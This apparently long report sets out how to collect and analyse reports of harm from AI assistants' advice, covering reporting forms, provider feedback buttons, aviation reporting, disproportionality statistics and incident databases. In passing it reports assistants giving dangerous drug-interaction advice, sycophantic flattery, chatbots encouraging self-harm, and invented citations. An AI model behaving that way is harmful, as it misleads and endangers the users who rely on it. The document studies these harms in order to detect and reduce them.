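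A reporting form can include an optional question about the error, such as "Has anyone told you what was wrong with the answer?" Reviewers can check a report faster if it names the error, and complaints that say what is wrong help a model fix its answer. The question should be optional because a confused user might abandon a form that requires a diagnosis, and an expert can add the diagnosis later from the transcript if the report is submitted.

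The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues is partly suited to non-experts. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining why, and mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. But they also have to give the model's version and the suspected contributing factors, which most lay users could not do. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report voluntarily.

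A reporting form should be short enough not to put people off but still give reviewers the details they need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the person's location. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The software usually has these details already, so a form inside the assistant can attach them and ask the reporter only a few questions.

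Here is an example of such a form, as the daughter might complete it:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who are you reporting for? | My mother. She is sitting next to me. |
| What did she want help with? | Whether she could take ibuprofen for her knee. She is on warfarin. |
| What did she do, or decide not to do, after reading the answer? | Took ibuprofen with food every day. |
| What happened next, and when? | Black stools, then she fainted on 26 October. Four days in hospital with a bleeding stomach. |
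| Is anyone still following the advice? | No, she has stopped. |
| Has anyone told you what was wrong? (optional) | The hospital pharmacist said you shouldn't take the two together. |
| How sure are you of the dates? | Hospital date certain. She started the tablets around 5 October. |
| May we read the conversation? | Yes, but only the part about her knee. |
| May we contact you again? | Yes, by email, for three months. |
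| *Attached with her mother's consent* | *Conversation of 5 October 2026, 19:42; model and version; phone app; United Kingdom; web search off* |

A pharmacist can see from the report that the advice was dangerous, even though the report does not prove that ibuprofen caused the bleed. The question about what the user decided *not* to do is for people such as the benefits claimant who never applied.

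If the daughter reported from her own phone, the software could not find her mother's conversation. A shared link would solve this. People can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in (OpenAI, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*).

### Asking again when the result is known

Three weeks after the conversation, the woman may not remember that the advice came from an assistant. The deployer could remind her by sending a short message to users who have agreed to receive one:

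1. Did you follow the answer you received about your medicine?
2. Did it make you decide against doing something, such as seeing a doctor?
3. What has happened since?
4. Has anyone told you something different?

The right delay before sending the message depends on the advice. Two or three weeks may suit a question about painkillers, but a benefits claimant may wait months for a decision. The message should not mention what the advice was about, since another person may see it on the user's screen.

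Researchers have shown that people can be questioned weeks after receiving AI advice, but not that doing so detects harmful answers. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The advice had not improved participants' well-being when the researchers questioned them again after two to three weeks, but this average result could hide harm to a few people. No provider seems to have published results from routine follow-up of this kind. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, describe follow-up as critical to long-term health support and argue that most current AI agents do too little to support accountability.

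Follow-up can also help find errors that users have not noticed, because users only have to say what they did. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, of which 10,000 contain a harmful answer. The provider contacts a random 1% of users and gets 5,000 replies, about 50 of them from people who received a harmful answer. An expert could read all 5,000 conversations, but she might start with those of the 1,000 people who say they made an important decision. If 40 of the 50 are in this group, she will find a harmful answer in one conversation out of 25, instead of one in 100.

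### What the main assistants' buttons do now

| Assistant | What the user does | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Presses thumbs-down, chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts, or fills in the web form | Confirms receipt of web forms and tells the content's owner if it takes action |
| Gemini | Signs in, presses "Bad response" and can add a reason and a comment | Attaches the conversation, has trained staff review feedback, and keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account |
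| Claude | Presses thumbs-down | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it |
| Perplexity | Presses a flag, or sends a link with the error and the expected result | Uses reports to improve answers |

The steps for ChatGPT come from OpenAI, and those for Gemini come from Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how the company handles feedback on Claude. Anthropic also invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers by email, according to ConductAtlas's *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

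Gemini and Claude already attach the conversation to the report, which is the most useful thing a provider can do for a lay reporter. But the instructions for these four assistants do not mention asking what the user did with the answer or whether anyone was harmed. Neither OpenAI nor Google promises to tell the reporter what its reviewers found. If the daughter pressed thumbs-down on the ibuprofen answer, her report might look just like one from someone who disliked its tone.

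These buttons may not work for a deployer's staff. Administrators can switch off feedback in business versions of Claude, and Google prevents school users and some users with work accounts from adding comments to their ratings.

Smaller services can do better. Law Cyborg's *How to Report an Incorrect or Unhelpful Answer* describes a legal assistant that lets users report any answer anonymously with a short note. Staff can see the reported conversation but not the rest of the user's history.

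### Protection and feedback in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been discussing how low their clearance allowed them to fly. AOPA's *Secret is safe* recounts that United Airlines had already warned the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that its own crews found the wording of such clearances confusing, but the FAA had not known what to do with the information. The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months.

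The pilots' union argued that the body that punishes pilots could not also collect their reports, so the space agency NASA took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has four features that an AI channel might copy:

| Feature | In aviation | In an AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operator | NASA collects the reports and the FAA enforces the rules | An independent body, or at least a team that does not manage the staff who report |
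| Confidentiality | Analysts may telephone the reporter, then remove her details and destroy the original report | The same, but keeping contact details until the follow-up is over |
| Limited immunity | The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for some violations | A promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report |
| Feedback | Alerts to those who can fix the problem, a monthly newsletter and a public database | A reply to each reporter and a regular list of wrong answers |

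The immunity applies only if the violation was accidental and didn't involve a crime or an accident, the pilot has had no violations in the past five years, and she reports within ten days. Patients and tenants have no licence to lose, so immunity would do nothing for them. It could help an adviser who has passed an assistant's wrong answer on to a client, though her employer can't protect her from a court or a professional regulator.

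About 42% of aviation reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA, so fear of punishment is not the only reason people file them. But the people who file them are mostly pilots, air traffic controllers and other professionals who can recognise a hazard. The system is therefore a better model for reporting by advisers and clinicians than by their clients.

The FAA pays for most of the work and NASA pays for the director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) credits with protecting confidentiality. The drawback of this independence is that NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem. When it relayed a concern about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, it had to rely on the airport, which agreed to repaint them. An independent AI channel would therefore need providers to promise an answer by a fixed date.

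For a user who reports an AI's advice, the most useful feedback is whether the advice was wrong, because she may still be following it. She should hear this as soon as an expert has checked the answer. A later message can tell her about any changes to the model. Drug safety research suggests that people who hear nothing after a report become less willing to send another.

### From single reports to a pattern

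One client who misses an appeal deadline may have misread the answer. If six clients in a month say that the same assistant gave them three months instead of one, the charity should suspect the assistant. Dai and colleagues call a system built to find such patterns aggregated individual reporting. It has three components:

- People report specific experiences with a particular AI system.
- The organisation in charge combines the reports over time to evaluate that system.
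- If the evaluation reaches certain results, the organisation acts on them, for example by withdrawing an update or warning clients.

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Providers may have private ones. Public incident databases do not qualify because they mostly collect news stories about many systems, which provide little evidence of how any one system usually behaves.

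Two American systems show why the second and third components matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is used to find reactions that people report unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

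In flaw disclosure, a researcher tests a model, finds a fault and reports it, usually with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. Longpre and others proposed a flaw disclosure system in 2025. Dai and colleagues consider it an important starting point, but it covers only individual reporting, not aggregating reports or acting on them.

Longpre and colleagues have since built FLARE-AI, a form with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. It begins with three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm, and then shows only the fields relevant to the answers. The reporter can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. This is an improvement, because even AI researchers often did not know where to report. But the 49 people consulted on the design were experts, and the people who tried early versions were security researchers,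 so it is unclear whether a tenant could complete the form.

Expert reports can also lead to fixes that ordinary users never see. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting for OLMo, an open language model. During the trial, the team changed the model's documentation to rule out legal advice. The change may help a company choosing a model, but a tenant is unlikely to read the documentation before asking about her eviction. User reports and expert reports work best together. For example, the daughter reports what happened, a pharmacist identifies the error, and the deployer sends the provider a proper flaw report.

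### If people report only what they notice

Aggregated reporting relies on people who believe they have experienced harm. Dai and colleagues accept that some of them will not report because it is too much trouble or because they don't know they can. An easier form and more publicity would help with both problems, but would not help users who mistakenly think the assistant gave them good advice.

A reporting channel can partly work around users' inability to judge outputs by letting them report events without having to recognise errors. For example, several people could report bleeding after asking about painkillers, even if none of them suspected the advice. Relatives and clinicians can also notice what the user missed. But if a claimant never learns that she qualified for a benefit, nobody has an event to report, and combining other people's reports will not reveal her case. Following up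 with users about their decisions might reveal it, provided that an expert reads the AI's original answer to her. That would be active surveillance, so the organisation should budget for experts' time as well as for a reporting form.

### Triage, false reports and privacy

A popular assistant could receive more reports than people can read. If one in 100,000 conversations led to a report, a service with 100 million conversations a day would receive 1,000 reports daily, over three times the daily average of aviation reports NASA received in 2023. Two NASA analysts screen each aviation report within five working days. An AI provider would need software to sort reports, but a person should read every report of serious harm.

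The reviewer should first handle reports that somebody is still following dangerous advice, ideally on the day they arrive. She then finds the transcript, asks an expert to judge the answer and searches for other users who received the same advice. She should merge reports about the same conversation, such as those from a mother and daughter who both write in, as NASA merges reports about the same event. If two strangers received the same wrong answer, she should count two cases.

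Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. A provider can compare a supposed transcript with its own records. An independent body doesn't have those records, so it should ask for a shared link rather than a screenshot, which can be edited. Coordinated campaigns are harder to deal with because a sudden flood of similar reports may come from people trying to discredit a product, or it may be justified, as it was after the GPT-4o update. A reviewer therefore shouldn't delete reports just because they resemble each other, but she can check a random sample against the conversations. If 36 of 40 sampled reports have no matching conversation, she can set the campaign aside and still investigate the other four.

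Attaching a transcript can expose more than the reporter intends. Google says that a report about Gemini in its office software includes the prompts and the documents and emails that Gemini used as context. Some of those emails may come from people who never agreed to share them. Reporters should see what they are about to send and be able to remove parts of it. They should also be able to permit an investigation without letting the provider train models on the conversation. For sexual images of children, the form should direct people to the authorities and accept no attachments, because even possessing the images can be a crime.

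Removing the reporter's identity as soon as the report arrives protects her privacy, but the reviewer then cannot ask which tablets she took or tell her to stop taking them. The form could let reporters choose between an anonymous report and a confidential one. For confidential reports, the organisation can store the contact details separately, let only the person handling the case see them, and delete them on the date the reporter agreed to.

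## Finding a pattern in incomplete reports

A reporting channel may collect a few hundred reports about an AI assistant while most of the assistant's harmful answers go unreported. Analysts cannot investigate every kind of complaint, so they need a way to choose which ones to pursue. Drug regulators have the same problem, and a standard first step is to compare the reports about one product with the reports about all the others.

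### Comparing one version with the others

Suppose a provider has 400 reports about the newest version of its assistant, 12 of which concern drug interactions. It also has 4,000 reports about its other versions, 30 of which concern drug interactions. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = (12 / 400) / (30 / 4,000) = 3% / 0.75% = 4

If drug interactions made up the same share of reports about every version, the analyst would expect three such reports about the new one. She can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use each version, because the reports on other subjects are a rough substitute for that number.

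Twelve reports is a small number, so the ratio needs a margin of error. By the formula in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, the 95% range is

PRR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/12 − 1/400 + 1/30 − 1/4,000))

This gives 2.1 to 7.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the ratio on 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK. A signal required at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 19. The method produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further work. A provider should therefore keep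 a list of known faults so that its analysts don't keep rediscovering them.

A ratio of 4 does not mean the new version is four times as dangerous. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research in which such ratios correlated with the risks found in epidemiological studies. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out that this research covered only 15 drug-reaction pairs, all chosen because the evidence against the drug was already strong.

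### How the ratio misleads

The expected number of reports about drug interactions is the number of harmful answers on that subject (H) multiplied by the chance that each leads to a report (r). If T is the total number of reports on all subjects, the ratio is roughly

PRR = (H₁ / H₂) × (r₁ / r₂) × (T₂ / T₁)

where 1 stands for the new version and 2 for the others. Only the first fraction concerns harmful advice about drug interactions, but a change in any of the three will move the ratio:

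| Change to the worked example | New version | Other versions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 400 | 30 of 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Broken links in the new version draw 800 extra reports | 12 of 1,200 | 30 of 4,000 | 1.3 |
| Broken links in the other versions draw 4,000 extra reports | 12 of 400 | 30 of 8,000 | 8.0 |
| A news story triples the new version's reports about drug interactions | 36 of 424 | 30 of 4,000 | 11.3 |
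| A news story triples all reports about the new version | 36 of 1,200 | 30 of 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Every kind of harm doubles in the new version | 24 of 800 | 30 of 4,000 | 4.0 |

In the second row, reports of an obvious fault hide a dangerous one. Drug researchers call this effect masking. The analyst can leave the reports about broken links out of both groups and recalculate the ratio. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes a similar check. One drug accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a much larger comparison group. They note that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. This offers little reassurance about AI, where the databases are small and users rarely report errors they can't recognise.

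Publicity about a particular harm distorts the ratio, while general publicity about a product has little effect on it. The distortion can also spread to similar products. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug whose withdrawal led people to report the same kind of muscle damage from related drugs. The review adds that in recent studies, researchers consider publicity less of a problem for detecting signals than they did in earlier ones. An analyst can check for distortion by calculating the ratio from reports that arrived before the publicity. Some faults attract publicity more easily than others. Dai and colleagues observe that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 made for funny posts, whereas news of a serious fault that affects few users may never spread.

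Differences in how often users notice errors are harder to see in the data. Suppose the new version is popular with pharmacists, who notice 40% of wrong answers about drug interactions, while users of the other versions notice 10%. If everything else is equal, the ratio will be 4 even though all the versions are equally bad. Investigating the pharmacists' version would still uncover a real fault, but the analyst might wrongly tell users of the other versions that theirs were safer.

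Testing each group of users with planted errors would show how much the groups differ in noticing them. The analyst can also calculate separate ratios for professionals and the public. According to the European Medicines Agency, separate analyses by age or region detected more true reactions and raised fewer false alarms in large international databases, but they may not help in small ones.

An update that makes every kind of answer worse will leave the ratio unchanged, as the last row of the table shows, so the analyst should also track the total number of reports per conversation.

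### Testing reports as they arrive

An analyst who tests the reports every week is more likely to raise a false alarm than one who tests them once. Suppose nothing is wrong, the same number of reports arrives each week, and each week she tests all the reports so far at the usual 5% level. Her chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about one in three. If she continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

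Checking many combinations has a similar effect. With 20 versions and 50 kinds of harm, she calculates 1,000 ratios, and about 25 will look significantly high by chance. Drug researchers sometimes correct for this. For example, *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a correction for multiple comparisons to the usual criteria.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to handle both problems. The method tests whether any group's share of the reports about a system is larger than its share of the system's users, so it requires knowing the latter for each group. One version of the test works like a series of bets.

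Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the analyst wants an alarm only if the group sends more than 20% of the reports. She starts with an imaginary stake of £1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that the stake *ever* reaches £20 is then at most one in 20, so she can check the stake after every report and raise the alarm at £20 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

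If the group actually sends half of the reports, the stake reaches £20 after about 17 reports. To watch 29 groups with the same overall risk, the analyst has to wait until one of the stakes reaches 29 × £20, or £580, which takes about 35 reports. The correction roughly doubles the wait, which seems a fair price for 29 groups. (The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.)

The researchers tried this on real reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they had arrived. With the alarm threshold set at a share of reports twice the group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk. But the researchers knew from hindsight which side effect to look for, and the test might have raised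 other alarms if it had covered every side effect.

They also simulated complaints from people refused a mortgage by one of three large US lenders. The refusals were real, so they could check which of 115 groups the lenders had refused unusually often despite healthy finances. At the lowest alarm level, 1.2 times a group's share of applicants, the betting test needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports. The first group it flagged had been refused despite healthy finances 65 to 70% more often than average. At 1.8 times, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, which is more than most organisations that deploy an assistant will ever receive.

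Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily it reports than average. In an example by Dai and colleagues, a group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average, and it files 1.75 times its share of all reports. Its risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If pharmacists might report four times as readily as other users, filing four times their share of reports would not show that they suffer more harm.

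### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

Unlike these two methods, capture-recapture can estimate how many failures are missing from the reports, if two sources have looked for the same failures. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a network of librarians finds 60 distinct failures and a review of the logs finds 80, with 12 on both lists. The log review found 12 of the librarians' 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, its 80 imply a total of 400:

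N = (60 × 80) / 12 = 400

The two sources together contain 60 + 80 − 12 = 128 failures, so an estimated 272 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12. The 95% range is about 260 to 700.

Deciding which failures match is harder than recognising a marked fish. A librarian might write "invented article" for the same failure that a log reviewer records as "fabricated source, history". If the analyst misses four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. She should set the rule for matching before she compares the lists.

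The two sources must also be independent, meaning that being on one list makes a failure neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If librarians tell the log reviewers what to look for and the overlap grows to 24, the estimate falls to 200. If librarians mostly see invented references while log reviewers mostly check medical advice, the overlap might be only four, giving an estimate of 1,200.

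Keeping the two teams apart is not enough, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the true total is 400, of which 100 are obvious and 300 subtle:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Found by librarians | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by log review | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Found by both | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Estimate | 100 | 300 | 171 |

The estimate from the combined lists is 171, less than half the true number. Separate estimates for obvious and subtle failures are correct, but the one for subtle failures depends on a single match. Such an underestimate is especially likely with AI because many harmful answers are subtle.

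The method also leaves out failures that neither source could find. If the log reviewers rely on an automated judge that wrongly rates ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, and nobody asks a librarian about it, that failure cannot appear on either list. The 400 is therefore an estimate of the failures that at least one source could find, and the real total is probably higher.

### Correcting for delay, exposure and publicity

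Two groups of researchers proposed methods in 2026 for judging whether a type of AI harm is growing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt the way health agencies track epidemics. They make up to three corrections to the incident counts, then sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

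The first is for reporting delay. Recent months always look quiet because some of their reports have yet to arrive. An analyst can divide each month's count by the share of reports that has normally arrived by that point, as in this invented example:

| Month of the harm | Reports received by 30 November | Share usually received by then | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72 | 90% | 80 |
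| October | 60 | 75% | 80 |
| November | 32 | 40% | 80 |

The amount of harm has not changed, even though the raw counts have fallen by more than half. The correction assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If a better form led people to report sooner, the estimate for November would be too high. The correction also cannot account for harm that nobody ever reports.

The second correction divides the number of incidents by a measurable proxy for exposure, which should rise and fall with use. The third uses Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention.

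The researchers tested the approach on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, which consists mostly of news stories. California's records provide an unusually good check because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision and the miles driven. The database and the California records barely matched (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect). The phases calculated from each agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. These exact figures may need correcting, because the paper reports 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period of only 74 months.

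Publicity explains some of the mismatch. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, news coverage and the number of incidents in the database both rose, even though Cruise's actual collisions fell almost to zero.

A second test covered 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for exposure. After the corrections, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The result held when the researchers varied their assumptions, but they had no independent record to check it against.

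Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. That seems right, although their demonstration is weak. They showed that a reader of the incident reports could pick out the main changes in self-driving deployment, but they had already seen the official collision record.

### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask a simpler question: between two periods, did exposure rise or fall, and did harm per exposure rise or fall? The answers lead to four categories:

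| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too poor to tell, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The researchers estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division, as 3/1.7 = 0.55.) This pattern is classed as "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

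The estimated improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported that the share of bad responses to "challenging" conversations fell from about 60% to 8% across successive models, and the researchers applied those rates to every chatbot. If other companies improved more slowly, the true fall was smaller. The absolute numbers are probably too high if ordinary conversations are easier to handle than challenging ones. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the probabilities were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

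The framework could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and nobody reports the failed ones. Calling them unclassifiable is more useful than reporting a trend based on news stories. A deployer with its own logs can measure exposure much more easily. For example, a charity can count its conversations about appeals and needs only a sample graded by experts to estimate the harm per conversation.

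### Deciding what to investigate

A count should never be the only reason to investigate or to do nothing. European regulators keep a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause. They look at reports of these conditions whatever the statistics show, as the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* explains. An AI provider could combine severity, plausibility and count in a similar way:

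| Severity | Plausibility | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Death, lasting injury or loss of a home | An expert thinks the answer could have contributed | After one report |
| A hospital stay, a missed legal deadline or a large financial loss | The transcript contains a wrong answer, or an expert thinks it likely | After one report with a transcript, or two without |
| Minor or easily reversed harm | The harm fits the advice | After three reports from different people, if the ratio is at least 2 and passes a corrected threshold |
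| Any | The answer was correct, or no such conversation took place | Not yet, but keep the report |

Choosing the numbers is a matter of judgement, because lower numbers catch dangerous faults sooner but make the team spend more time on false alarms. The European Medicines Agency advises organisations to test their rules on their own data. A provider could apply the table to last year's reports and see how many known faults it would have caught, how soon, and how many false alarms it would have raised.

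The 12 reports about drug interactions would qualify on every row except the last. The first report of a hospital stay with a wrong answer in the transcript should have been enough on its own.

### Confirming a signal by targeted testing

The 12 reports cannot also serve as proof, since they are the reason for the suspicion. The investigator needs fresh evidence, and with an assistant she can usually get it within days:

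1. Read the transcripts and write down a specific suspicion, such as "the new version overlooks a blood thinner mentioned earlier in the conversation".
2. Write 200 new questions that would expose this fault, in the words of ordinary users. Add some about drugs that are safe together, so that a version that warns against everything does not pass.
3. Put them to the new version and the previous one, with the same settings as in the reported conversations, including web search and any instructions from the deployer.
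4. Have pharmacists grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

Suppose the new version gets 24 of the 200 questions wrong (12%) and the old one gets 8 wrong (4%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider can restore the old version while it looks for the cause, but it also has to address the old version's 4% error rate, because the comparison doesn't show that either version is safe.

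If the new version makes no mistakes, it may still fail on some questions like these, but the investigator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The fault may depend on a long conversation or unusual wording, so she should replay the original transcripts several times before closing the case. If she confirms the fault, the provider should warn the users who received the same advice.

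## What incident databases and reporting laws capture

A provider can test a suspicion within days because it has its own reports and can query its own assistant. Regulators, researchers and journalists mostly depend on public incident databases and, in a few places, on reports that companies must file by law. Both usually record a harm only after somebody has learned of it, so they are likely to miss harm that nobody notices.

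### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, which invites submissions even from people who doubt that an event qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions that editors then ask: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

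By the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1,618, including 148 incidents added since the beginning of May (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Some of the new entries were for older events, such as a wrongful arrest in June 2021 and a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023 that a patient blamed on an AI navigation system.

The editors count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a scammer. The case of the woman with the sore knee could qualify if a pharmacist stopped her from taking ibuprofen and somebody published the story, but probably not if she took the tablets and was lucky. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", a separate category for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected.

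The AIAAIC Repository, which covers controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI (OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*). The public can submit reports through a form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which asks for the sender's real name and promises confidentiality. But under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident must be "sudden" and become public, which excludes a small error repeated for a year without publicity.

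The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead of submissions. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service gathers over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor, OECD's *AIM*, listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026.

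The fourth well-known source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its events from the AI Incident Database and has a language model label their causes, risks and severity. Anyone who cites the tracker and the database as two independent counts is therefore counting the same events twice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the tracker's size as 1,600 incidents.

### What the automated count includes

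The OECD monitor's total is about 11 times that of the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Its entry *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* covers the laboratory study in which people with access to an assistant stopped saying "I don't know" to film trivia. The monitor classes the study as an AI incident, with a model-written explanation that refers to "direct harm to human cognitive health". Editors at the AI Incident Database would file such a study as an issue, because it reports a pattern without identifying a harmful event in the world.

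The monitor applies the term "hazard" even more loosely. On 12 September 2026, it listed two separate hazards about AI company leaders who wanted to slow AI development down.

Duplicates result partly from the monitor's design. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD accepts that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death may therefore appear once when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles.

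Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident databases for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases. A language model estimated that those 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few of them discussed large numbers of users. The total an analyst reports can therefore depend heavily on whether they count individual cases or estimated instances of harm.

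Severity labels also call for caution. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports that when two reviewers independently rated ten incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model agreed with the reviewers as well as they agreed with each other on all five sets of labels, but only after the team had adjusted the model's instructions using the same ten incidents. Matching the reviewers is also not much help for severity, because they hardly agreed with each other.

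### Why ordinary bad advice rarely enters

A harm normally has to interest a journalist, a lawyer or an official before it reaches any of these databases. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that tangible harm is easier to detect than harm without a physical effect. Tangible harm also makes a better story and is easier to prove in court.

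Of the 148 incidents added between May and July, eleven are in the group for chatbots and personal harm, where one would expect to find dangerous advice. At least ten of these concern violence, threats, suicide, or a child who saw sexual and violent material. Wrong answers appear elsewhere in the batch, but mostly as invented citations in court filings and official documents, where somebody had a reason to check them. No incident involves a tenant who missed a deadline because of a chatbot, although this must have happened to some tenants.

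The database's contents also depend on what its editors choose to research. The batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to trends. TIME reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because the media paid more attention, but the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

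The largest test of this bias so far is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of harm and the failure most directly involved.

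All 1,331 cases reached the record through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up 447 cases, or a third. Invented or false output was the main failure in only 47 cases, or 3.5%.
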